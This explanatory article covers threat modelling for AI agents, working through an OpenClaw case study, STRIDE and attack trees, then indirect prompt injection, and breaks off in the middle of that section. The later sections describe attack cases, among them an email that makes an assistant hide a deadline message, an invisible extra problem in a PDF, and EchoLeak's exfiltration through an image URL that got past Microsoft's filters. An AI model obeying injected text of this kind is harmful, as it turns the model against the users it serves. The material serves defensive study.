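# Threat modelling of AI agents with tools, memory and external data sources

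## What an AI agent is made of and what a threat model asks

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to work out what could go wrong with its security and what to do about it. Engineers developed it for ordinary software, later extended it to vehicles and buildings, and now apply it to AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text) chooses the next step of a task and acts through tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. An agent can read a customer's complaint, look up the account and send a reply without a person approving each step. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to use those abilities against its owner.

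### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself only returns text, but most products surround it with other software. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a compound AI system, meaning one that handles a task with several interacting components. These may include repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch stored documents for the model to read) and outside tools. Zaharia and colleagues reported that 60% of applications built on language models at the data company Databricks already used some form of retrieval. One of their reasons for building such systems is access control. Training exposes a model to its whole training set, so a developer who wants to answer each user only from files that user may open has to build that control outside the model.

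Something also has to decide the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses this to distinguish workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the path, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. This matters a lot to a security reviewer, who can read a workflow's code to see which steps can follow which, whereas an agent's order of steps depends on what the model reads along the way.

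Published lists of an agent's parts differ mostly in their labels. The government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, brain, memory and action. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a community project on software security, cautions that most deployments build these capabilities into the agent's own software rather than running them as separate services. An agent's memory, for example, may be a folder of text files.

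### One developer's assistant

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its memory in a folder of text files. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw as its case study, in a hypothetical scenario where a solo developer runs an online booking platform and keeps the assistant on a personal workstation. The scenario is based on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings, with an email plugin added.

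The developer gives instructions over the messaging service Telegram. The email plugin lets the agent read customer support messages and answer them on the developer's behalf. The model is Claude, which Anthropic hosts and OpenClaw reaches over the internet. The agent's tools let it run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), drive a web browser, read and write files, send messages and search its memory. Its workspace holds the product's source code, its deployment scripts and a settings file with database credentials and access keys for other services.

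The agent can also use the shell to query the production database, which holds the live customer data, bookings and invoices. The website, payment software and reporting dashboard all depend on it.

### One request through the loop

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the stages of a run, from receiving a message to saving the session. A run might start when the developer sends one of the case's sample instructions, asking why a certain customer is getting errors.

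1. The message reaches the gateway, the program that connects the messaging channels, the model and the tools. The gateway finds the right session and assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive at this step. It contains OpenClaw's standing instructions, descriptions of installed add-ons (OpenClaw calls them skills), saved notes, the conversation so far and the new question.
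2. The gateway sends the context to Claude. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. Here a sensible first step would be a shell command that looks up the customer in the database.
3. The tool runs. OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator is to run shell commands on the host machine without asking for approval, as OpenClaw's *Security trust model* makes clear.
4. The command's output goes into the context, and the model chooses again. It might open a source file next, or search the customer's earlier emails. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops the run. The default time limit is 48 hours.
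5. The gateway sends the answer to Telegram and saves the session. The agent may also write a note for later.

The last step feeds the first, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent keeps dated daily notes and a shorter file of durable facts, preferences and decisions. OpenClaw loads the shorter file at the start of each session, and the agent can search the daily notes when needed. Over time, the agent moves material from the notes into the durable file without the user having to edit anything. Just before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it also runs a silent extra turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. Text that enters the context in one session can therefore return days later in a session about something else.

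### Why this arrangement needs a threat model

After a few passes through the loop, the context in the example may hold OpenClaw's instructions, the developer's question, rows from a database and a customer's email. The developer trusts these sources to very different degrees, but the model receives them as one stream of text.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts language models with older software, which treats untrusted input as data. A conventional booking site just stores what a customer types in the "comments" box, but a language model may read the same words as an instruction and act on them. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, writing text that the model follows as though it came from someone with authority.

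In a plain chatbot, the damage would mostly be limited to a bad answer, but an agent's output also starts actions. Van hamme and colleagues compare prompt injection to code injection, an older attack that makes a program run an intruder's commands, because the injected text gets whatever powers the host program has. They think existing defences make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out, so the harm depends on what the agent's tools and permissions allow. OpenClaw's developers similarly advise users to assume that people can manipulate the model, and to decide first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act.

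An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The model may misread a routine request and write a faulty database command, which the shell will run. According to Microsoft, the same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a test once does not guarantee that the agent will behave the same way next time.

### Assets, threats and weaknesses

An asset is anything worth protecting. Van hamme and colleagues list seven in the example: the access credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the agent application, the production database and the platform's customers. Customers are on the list because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, and an attacker could use this to ask for their passwords.

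Security engineers usually divide harm to an asset into three kinds. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads what they aren't allowed to, integrity is lost when data or behaviour changes in a way it should not, and availability is lost when the asset stops working for the people who need it. In the booking database, an outsider could obtain customer records, a wrong command could corrupt the invoices, and a very heavy query could slow the database until the website and payments stop.

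The assets to list depend on who is doing the modelling. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys compound AI systems down to the hardware, and its assets include training data and the model's internal parameters. The solo developer holds neither, since Claude belongs to Anthropic. Two of the survey's other assets also apply to the developer: the stored knowledge that a model consults, whose integrity determines whether answers are correct, and users' queries, which may contain medical or financial details.

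The ratings also involve judgement. In the OpenClaw case, Van hamme and colleagues assess conversation history and memory for integrity only, and mark confidentiality as not applicable. That looks debatable, because OpenClaw writes tool results into its session transcripts, and the history could well contain the customer records that earlier queries returned.

A threat is something that could harm an asset, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it happen. An attacker could steal the agent's access tokens (a threat) because OpenClaw stores them unencrypted on disk (a vulnerability). The attack surface is every point where an attacker could put something into the system or get something out. In the example, it includes the support inbox, Telegram, any web page the browser opens and the files in the workspace. It also includes outgoing channels, because an email the agent sends can carry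 data out.

### Reading a data flow diagram

A list of an agent's parts does not show how one part can affect another. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet, for example when a bad retrieval misleads the planning step. Microsoft likewise finds that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components.

A data flow diagram shows those meetings, with symbols for processes (running programs), data stores, outside parties and the flows of data between them. Lines across the diagram mark trust boundaries, the places where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. In the example, the gateway is in the middle. The table lists the main flows in the deployment, as Van hamme and colleagues describe it.

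| Connection | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | The developer's instructions | Replies |
| Email | Customers' support messages | Answers in the developer's name |
| Anthropic's Claude | The next step, or a final reply | The context |
| Shell and file tools | Command output, file contents | Commands, edits |
| Production database, through the shell | Customer, booking and invoice records | Queries and changes |
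| Browser | Text of web pages | Page requests and other actions |
| Memory files | Notes from earlier sessions | New notes |

An analyst reads such a diagram by starting with an outside party and following the arrows inward. A customer's email crosses a boundary when it reaches the gateway. It then joins the context that goes to the model, and the model's answer can become a shell command. The shell can reach the database, so there is a path from a stranger's email to every booking record, even though no arrow connects the two directly. The analyst then follows the arrows outward from the database to see where a record could go.

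The diagram also shows what a protective measure covers. OpenClaw can run tools in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, but the sandbox contains only the shell and file tools. The browser and the messaging tool run outside it, on the gateway's machine, so closing the sandbox's network connection does not stop outgoing email.

Published descriptions differ on whether OpenClaw's sandbox is on by default. Van hamme and colleagues describe it as off, while *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the OpenClaw community, labels it the default. The project's own trust model allows unprompted commands on the host machine, which fits the first account better. A developer who copied the draft's diagram without checking the settings could include a boundary that doesn't exist on the workstation. Microsoft advises modelling the system as it really runs,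 which helps prevent this kind of mistake.

Boundaries also differ in strength. The OpenClaw draft marks five: access to the messaging channels, separation between sessions, tool execution, external content and the supply of add-ons. For channel access, the gateway checks each sender against a list of allowed contacts, which ordinary code can enforce. For external content, OpenClaw wraps fetched text in markers and adds a security notice. These are also just text for the model to read, and the draft acknowledges that the model may ignore them.

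OpenClaw's developers support one trust boundary per gateway, with a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. They warn that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over its tools. The email plugin also doesn't fit well with this assumption, because the support inbox lets the booking platform's customers message the agent, and they are not such a team.

### The four questions and the finished document

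In 2020 fifteen practitioners and academics published a short statement of the field's common ground. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the work to four questions, which OWASP's guide repeats for agents:

- What system are we looking at?
- What can go wrong with it?
- How will we respond?
- Was our work good enough?

The last question varies slightly between versions. The Manifesto, which Adam Shostack co-wrote, asks about a "good enough" job, while *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) asks whether "we" did a good job.

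According to a University of Wisconsin course chapter, answering the first question means identifying the users, the active components, the data they work on and the trust boundaries. For the booking assistant, the asset list and the data flow diagram contain most of this information. Analysts answer the second question by identifying threats, using aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, or attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps.

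Answering the third question means choosing a response to each threat, which requires some order of priority. A common way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact, as Van hamme and colleagues do. Microsoft objects that this breaks down at very large scale, where a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day. It would set priority by impact and use likelihood only to choose the kind of response. This objection is much weaker for one developer's assistant than for a product with users all over the world.

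OpenClaw's draft shows roughly what a finished threat model looks like. It starts with a table of the components it covers, followed by the trust boundaries and six data flows. The rest is a catalogue of threats. Each entry describes the attack, its route, the components affected, existing protections, the remaining risk and what to do next. The entry for token theft, for instance, lists malware and exposed backups among the routes, and gives file permissions as the only current protection. It rates the remaining risk as high and recommends encrypting the tokens and replacing them regularly.

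The draft rates the remaining risk from direct prompt injection as critical because OpenClaw detects suspicious messages but does not block them. Yet the project closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past an access rule, a login check or the sandbox. These positions are compatible because the draft describes risk, while the policy on reports defines what counts as a bug in OpenClaw's code. But a developer who looked only at the list of accepted vulnerabilities would miss this critical risk.

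The fourth question needs to be asked again whenever the system changes. The Manifesto values continuous refinement over a single delivery. For example, a threat model of the booking assistant made before the developer installed the email plugin would be missing the arrow from the customers to the gateway.

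## STRIDE and attack trees before AI agents

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 for products like Windows and Office. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier developed attack trees in the same decade, using an ordinary safe as his main example. Many later papers apply these methods to smart devices and industrial plants.

### A checklist for Microsoft's own products

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) asked every Microsoft product team to consider six types of threat during the design phase. It covered server and desktop versions of Windows, client/server programs such as the Exchange mail server, desktop applications such as Office, and web and media software. The paper appeared in an internal company journal, and the public could not read it for over a decade, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*.

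Some of its advice makes sense only for that product range. Kohnfelder and Garg thought elevation of privilege, where someone gains rights they shouldn't have, did not apply to desktop applications, because those leave permissions to the operating system. They also noted that software security typically takes physical security for granted, but they could already see this becoming harder to justify. They wanted product reviews to make recommendations about physical threats even when the product couldn't deal with them.

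They listed a few other problems that software alone could not solve. One was privilege misuse, where someone with administrator rights browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. They had people in mind, but the booking assistant in the OpenClaw case is in much the same position whenever it reads a customer's email while it has access to the shell and the production database.

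### Six threats and six properties

Each STRIDE category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. Three of these properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other three concern who is acting, what they may do and whether anyone can later prove what they did. The table follows the chart Shostack published for Microsoft's developers in *stride chart* (2007).

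| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Changing a program file on disk |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone who may not see it | Publishing a customer list on a website |
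| Denial of service | Availability | Denying users a service or making it worse | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining abilities without permission | A remote internet user running commands |

Repudiation is the least obvious of the six STRIDE threats because the system may keep working perfectly. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives the example of a salesperson who submits revised figures that overwrite the old ones and can then plausibly deny having done it. The defence is mostly good record-keeping, so deleting a log counts as a repudiation threat as well as tampering.

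The categories overlap, and one type of threat often leads to another. An attacker who poses as an administrator (spoofing) can shut the system down (denial of service). If someone deletes a salesperson's machine from the list of approved systems, the salesperson can no longer register sales. An analyst could classify this as tampering or denial of service. Hernan and colleagues call it tampering and advise readers not to worry much about the label.

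### Going through the diagram

The original text named the threats but gave no procedure for finding them on a diagram. Many early sessions at Microsoft relied on brainstorming. Shostack (2008) writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that brainstorming may work for experts, but even they struggle to be complete and to get the same result twice. The company's advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, a point Shostack liked to make by asking security experts to think like a professional chef.

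Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard then analysed past security flaws and found that certain threats tend to cluster around certain types of element in a data flow diagram. Microsoft turned this into a method called STRIDE per element:

| Element | Threats to check |
|---|---|
| Outside party (a person or another system) | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process (running code) | All six |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
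| Data store | The same three, plus repudiation if it holds logs |

The engineer draws the diagram, looks up each element in the chart and asks how each listed threat could happen there. Hernan and colleagues demonstrate this with a fictional company, Fabrikam, that wants to collect accounting files from its sales force and produce weekly reports. The server side of their first sketch has two processes, two data stores and three data flows. The chart gives 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 combinations of element and threat to check, not counting those for the salespeople. Shostack reports that typical diagrams at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, so the lists could get long.

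The sketch also mistakenly showed nobody reading the sales data in the analysis database, because the customer hadn't mentioned that part. Hernan and colleagues added the missing reader. They also removed the inner workings of the salespeople's computers from the diagram and showed the computers as outside parties. An attacker can contact Fabrikam's server without using Fabrikam's software, so a detailed drawing of that software would give a false sense of security.

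With a better diagram, the questions become quite specific:

- **The flow of sales files to the server.** Someone could alter or read the files as they cross the internet. Someone could also block the server on the last day of a quarter, when the loss of sales data would hurt most.
- **The process that collects the files.** An impostor server could receive everything that the salespeople try to submit. If an attacker can make the real process run their own code, they can do almost anything else on the list.
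- **The analysis database.** An attacker could fill it up until it refuses new data or overwrites old data. Insiders with legitimate access might also misuse it.

Hernan and colleagues suggest spending less time on flows that stay inside one trust boundary, such as the one from the analysis process to its database, than on flows from outside. They describe a theorist who would skip such a flow because both ends are trusted, and a practitioner who would answer that anything can fail, and they side with neither. They also point out that the designers might later move the database to another machine, which would expose the flow.

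In Microsoft's process, engineers first try to remove each threat by redesigning the system. If they can't, they use a standard protection or, failing that, a custom one, with caution. As a last resort, they may accept the risk if company policy allows it. Finally, they check that the diagram matches the finished code and that they have addressed every threat.

Even a complete chart doesn't prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues admit that parts which each resist spoofing may be open to it once combined, and that threats often appear only then. Joining two systems often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on, such as that nobody would reach it from the internet.

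Shostack is also modest about the chart, which reflects the kinds of flaw Microsoft issues updates for. He expected other organisations to extend or replace it. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, he replied that he claimed only that it was useful. Ten years of use inside a large company is decent evidence that it is useful, but does not show how many threats the method missed.

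### Attack trees

An analyst using STRIDE goes through the parts of a system and considers what could happen to each, while an analyst building an attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and works out how the attacker could reach it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the idea to a wide audience of programmers, but Schneier had applied for a patent on it in December 1996. Engineers had already used similar trees to trace faults in critical systems.

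The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal. The nodes below it are ways of reaching that goal, the nodes below those are ways of achieving each of them, and so on down to the leaves, which are individual actions. Every node above the leaves is either an OR node, where any one branch is enough, or an AND node, where the attacker must complete all the branches.

The analyst researches a value for each leaf and calculates the rest from the bottom up. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, while an AND node is possible only if all of them are. Costs work differently:

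- The cost of an OR node is the cost of its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose.
- The cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches, because the attacker has to pay for every step.

The magazine article shows most of the attack costs for the safe only in drawings, but the patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998), lists them all in its text. Schneier made up the numbers as examples.

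- Open the safe (OR): **$10,000**
  - Learn the combination (OR): **$20,000**
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): **$20,000**
      - Bribe them: $60,000
      - Blackmail them: $100,000
      - Threaten them: $20,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): **$60,000**
        - Listen to a conversation: $20,000
        - Get someone to say the combination: $40,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
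  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Get the installer to install it badly: $100,000

The figures in bold are calculated, starting from the deepest node. Eavesdropping needs both of its steps, so it costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is to threaten them, at $20,000. This is also cheaper than finding the combination written down, so learning the combination costs $20,000. At the root, the attacker compares $20,000, $30,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and cuts the safe open for $10,000.

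The tree is most useful for showing how much a defence would raise the cost of an attack. Suppose the owner gets a tougher safe that would cost an attacker $200,000 to cut open. The cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $20,000, because the attacker will threaten someone instead. If the owner also protects against threats, it rises to $30,000, the cost of picking the lock.

Schneier does a similar exercise in the article with only the attacks that need no special equipment. There he swaps two of the prices, so that a bribe costs $20,000 and a threat $60,000. If the owner pays staff enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest of these attacks costs $60,000 instead of $20,000.

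The right values depend on the attacker, so the same tree can lead to different conclusions for different attackers. Schneier notes that organised criminals may accept an expensive attack and a risk of prison, whereas bored graduate students will usually avoid bribery and blackmail.

His second example, the email encryption program PGP, shows why the method appealed to people in security. Users argued about how long the encryption key should be. But the tree for reading someone's encrypted email includes several ways to avoid the encryption, such as recording what the victim types, and these are far easier than breaking the key. A longer key, like the tougher steel, would therefore add little protection.

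### Likelihoods and missing branches

A tree can also include probabilities, which the analyst multiplies at an AND node. The patent gives a 60% chance of managing to listen to the conversation and a 20% chance of getting someone to say the combination, so eavesdropping has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance of success.

The patent gives the wrong rule for an OR node. It adds the chances of the attacks, provided they are independent, but Schneier's own figures of 70% for picking the lock and 80% for cutting the safe open would then add up to 150%. Addition works only if no two of the attacks could both succeed. For independent attacks, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail, which for these two is 1 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 94%. The same calculation over the whole tree gives about 98% for an attacker who tries everything.

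Independence is a strong assumption. If the safe is well made, picking and cutting will both be harder than expected, and multiplying the two chances of failure will overstate the danger. The patent gives a formula for two attacks that depend on each other, but the analyst must estimate how often they succeed together, and there is rarely any data on that.

The more basic weakness is that someone has to think of the branches. Schneier tells analysts to try to think of all the attacks on each goal, then hand the tree to someone else to add more, possibly over several months. This is the brainstorming that Microsoft found hard to teach. Omissions matter a lot in a cost tree because the root takes the cost of the cheapest attack, so missing one cheaper attack makes the answer wrong. The patent suggests adding a leaf called "unknown attack" to the OR nodes, with a low cost if the analyst has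 spent little time on the problem. The leaf makes the possible omission explicit, but its cost is a guess about how thorough the analyst has been.

People still built on the idea. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) counts more than 30 methods that draw attacks and defences as trees or similar graphs.

### Connected devices

The Internet of Things (IoT) is the network of everyday objects, such as cameras and thermostats, that connect to the internet. It undermined the old assumption that hardware is physically secure. A company can lock its server in a room, but anyone can buy the same doorbell camera as their neighbour and open it up.

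Writers on IoT security therefore often divide a system into three layers. The device layer is the hardware, with its sensors and built-in software. The network layer carries the data, and the application layer contains the online service and the phone app. This split helps an analyst remember threats that a review of the software alone would miss, such as someone prying a memory chip off the board. It can also hide attacks that move between layers, unless the analyst follows them.

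In 2016, a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried a short list of factory-set passwords. The captured devices formed a botnet, and the people controlling it could make every device send traffic to one target at once. That October, a flood of this traffic hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find the addresses of websites, and many large sites became unreachable.

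Each step in that chain fits a STRIDE category. Using the factory password is spoofing, taking control of the device is elevation of privilege, and the flood is denial of service. But a camera's owner might notice nothing, so a threat model of that one camera could reasonably rate the password as a small problem. The worst harm fell on a company that had nothing to do with the camera, and an analyst would see that harm only by writing out every step in order.

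Researchers had to extend attack trees as well. RIoTS, a framework by Timothy Kieras, Junaid Farooq and Quanyan Zhu, brings the suppliers of a device's components into the analysis. If one supplier made two components, or their two suppliers secretly work together, a single hostile party can get past both, even if the tree shows them as separate obstacles that an attacker would have to defeat. This is the same independence problem as in the safe example, and it is easy to overlook here because a diagram of the device normally doesn't show who made each component.

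### Power grids and waterworks

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense or control a physical process, as in a power grid, a water treatment plant or a car. The most cited attempt to apply STRIDE to such systems is a 2017 paper by Khan and colleagues on microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. According to Elleman, Christian and Hale in *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure*, Khan and colleagues acknowledged that data flow diagrams represent physical equipment poorly, and they limited their analysis to the components that a cyberattack could affect.

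Analysing only network attacks is a sensible way to get a usable result, but it leaves out a good part of what can go wrong, including physical intrusion. In 2013 an intruder got into a water treatment plant in Chatsworth, Georgia, and changed the chemical settings, affecting about 400 residents.

Other researchers changed the method itself. In 2012 Yampolskiy and colleagues, who were studying drones, added four symbols to the data flow diagram, including ones for physical components and physical signals. They did not change the six threat categories. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems*, another microgrid study, kept STRIDE but used a classification of known attacks to guide the search for threats.

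Elleman and colleagues go furthest, with a version they call CPSTRIDE. A flow in their diagrams can be water or electricity as well as data, and a store can be a tank of disinfectant. They add two types of element: devices, such as pumps and sensors, and links, such as pipes. Confidentiality becomes "containment", which covers preventing chemical leaks as well as keeping information secret. They also drop Microsoft's chart and treat every element as potentially open to all six threats.

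They tried this on a model of a drinking water plant, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help fill in the threats. They found threats from aerial and underwater drones to 53 elements, or 58% of the total, that they think ordinary STRIDE would probably have missed. This is plausible, because ordinary STRIDE has no symbol for a pipe. But it is their own judgement, and a water company can't work out from a long list of conceivable drone attacks which ones to spend money on preventing. The figures also imply a diagram of roughly 90 elements, so with six threats for each, someone has to check well over 500 combinations.

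### What the diagrams leave out

Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed the research on these systems and found only 15 papers worth close analysis. Eleven of them applied or proposed a particular method. Four used STRIDE and two used attack trees. That is too few to support broad conclusions, but the complaints are fairly consistent with what people who adapted STRIDE had found.

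The main problem with threat modelling for industrial plants is that analysts borrowed their models from office IT. STRIDE depends on a data flow diagram, and an accurate one may be impractical or even impossible to draw for a large plant. Engineers can't assume that data passing between the computers and the machinery is available, accurate or intact. STRIDE's six categories also cover only harm to data and services, not physical damage such as a burst pipe or a damaged valve. Huang and colleagues recommend bringing in specialists in the physical process to add the dependencies between the computers and the machinery to the model.

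They also find most of the attack scenarios too simple. Their counterexample is a six-month intrusion, adapted from the professional experience of one of them. Two attackers work together against a control network that has no connection to the outside:

1. In January and February, they get into the organisation's office network and then into the computer of an engineer who works on the control system.
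2. In March, malicious software reaches the isolated network on the engineer's USB drive. In April, the same drive carries information about the control system back out.
3. In May, a second program, built with that information, goes in by the same route and suppresses the alarms.
4. In June, it manipulates the field equipment and disrupts the service.

Huang and colleagues lay these events out using the "kill chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into stages, from first reconnaissance to final damage. The timeline shows that a person with a USB drive was the connection, which a diagram of network connections would miss. It also shows how many chances the defenders had. Huang and colleagues add that failure in these systems tends to be gradual, so there may be time to step in before everything stops.

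Engineers usually model threats at the design stage, but a plant may run for many years while its attackers keep learning. The eleven security experts interviewed for *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* reported that teams often don't update the threat model when they modify the system. The experts also had trouble applying what they had learned from one kind of system to another, and relied mostly on colleagues' opinions and checklists to judge a threat model's quality.

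At least one of the same difficulties appears in the literature on AI agents. Hernan and colleagues warned about joining systems together, and both Zhang and colleagues and Microsoft found the same problem where an AI system's components meet.

Other parallels are looser, and Huang and colleagues do not draw them. Agents, like power plants, are hard to diagram accurately, but for a different reason. The model chooses its steps during the run, so the arrows show only what could happen. The harm can also extend beyond the system shown in the diagram, for instance when a customer believes an email from the booking assistant and sends back a password.

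## Prompt injection through the data an agent reads

An AI agent reads a lot of text by people its user doesn't know, such as web pages, incoming emails, support tickets and news feeds. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will later read, and doesn't need a password or a bug in the code.

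### From an email to an action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that looks like ordinary marketing.
2. The user makes the request, and the agent calls its email tool to read the inbox.
3. The tool returns the recent messages, and the attacker's email enters the context with the rest.
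4. The attacker's email contains an instruction to mark a different message as read and leave it out of the summary. That message is about a critical contract deadline. The model treats the instruction as part of its task.
5. The model asks the email tool to mark the message as read, and the tool does so.
6. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Every step here follows the access rules. Anyone may send the user an email, and the agent has permission to read messages and mark them as read. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has more rights than the attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf.

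In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, often trying to get around the developer's rules, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. *AutoPI* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. The model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message and d is all other data, including documents, tool results, web pages, recalled memory and messages from other agents. The model should follow s and u, but not any instructions in d. An indirect injection is text x that an attacker places in d and that makes the model violate the intent of s or u.

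Injected text doesn't have to look malicious. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of a five-question algebra quiz and asking for worked answers. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem that a human reader couldn't see but software could extract. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. The answers were correct and did no harm, but whoever wrote the PDF had changed the assignment in a way the user couldn't see.

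### Why models mix up instructions and data

The whole context reaches the model as one stream of text, as Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026). Markers like OpenClaw's don't solve this, because the model learns what they mean from training and no code enforces them. Programmers can avoid a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database won't run the text as a command.

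Telling the model to ignore every instruction outside the user's message would make agents much less useful. A coding agent often has to follow the setup instructions in a project's files, and a user may ask an assistant to handle the requests in a colleague's email. An agent should instead consider whether the source of an instruction has any authority to give it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as an "authority mismatch", in which outside content influences the agent's behaviour without any right to direct it.

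Some evidence suggests that models carry information internally about which text is instructions and which is data, but that this information doesn't reliably control what they do next. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish instructions from data even when the content and format changed, yet the models could still follow injected text.

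Yu and colleagues then compared runs in which an attack succeeded with runs in which the model resisted, and used the difference to edit the model's internal activity. Edits just before the action, or at the injected text, made attacks succeed less often, while edits at random positions had little effect. This might eventually lead to a defence, but the edits that worked for one input channel transferred poorly to others.

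### The first demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Earlier work had mostly dealt with users who attacked a model through their own prompts. Greshake and colleagues argued that when a model processes text retrieved from outside sources, it is much like running untrusted code.

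An attacker can leave an injection on a website or in a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail. The attacker can also trick users into pasting it themselves, or hide it in an image. In one test, Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in the browser, and text on the page that was invisible to the user affected its behaviour.

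The paper's list of possible harms covers most of what later researchers have worried about, including data theft, fraud, false summaries, emails that spread an injection from one assistant to the next, and injections that persist because the model copies them into memory. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible against real products, but they were individual examples with no measured success rates.

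### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. They named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack began with one email from outside the organisation.

Copilot uses retrieval, so an employee's question could cause it to fetch the attacker's email and confidential material into the same context. The email's instructions made the model write sensitive information from that context into a web address on a server that the attacker controlled. A server's operator can see the full address of each request, so a request to that address would deliver the information to the attacker.

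Willison (2025) had already seen such attacks in a dozen other products, where the data usually left when the user clicked a link. EchoLeak needed no click, because Copilot's interface could load an image from the address automatically. The employee had to use Copilot for something but didn't need to open the email, which is why people call it a "zero-click" attack.

Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded two of Microsoft's defences: a classifier built to detect injected instructions and a measure that removes links from Copilot's answers. Aim Labs called the technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text had led the model to use data that the outsider had no right to see.

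Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attacker could take anything in Copilot's context. It dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025 and Aim Labs' public report to 11 June. The exposure is serious but less than access to every file in the company, because the context holds only what Copilot has retrieved.

According to Microsoft's advisory, the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Copilot's default configuration put customers at risk. Customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix.

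In this attack, the data could leave through the answer on the employee's screen, so Copilot didn't need a shell or permission to send email. An analyst drawing a data flow diagram could easily treat that answer as the final output and omit the arrow from it to the internet.

Willison blames a combination that he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but not every injection. The attacker in the email example only wanted the user to miss a deadline, which doesn't require sending data out.

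### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest public measurement comes from a red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

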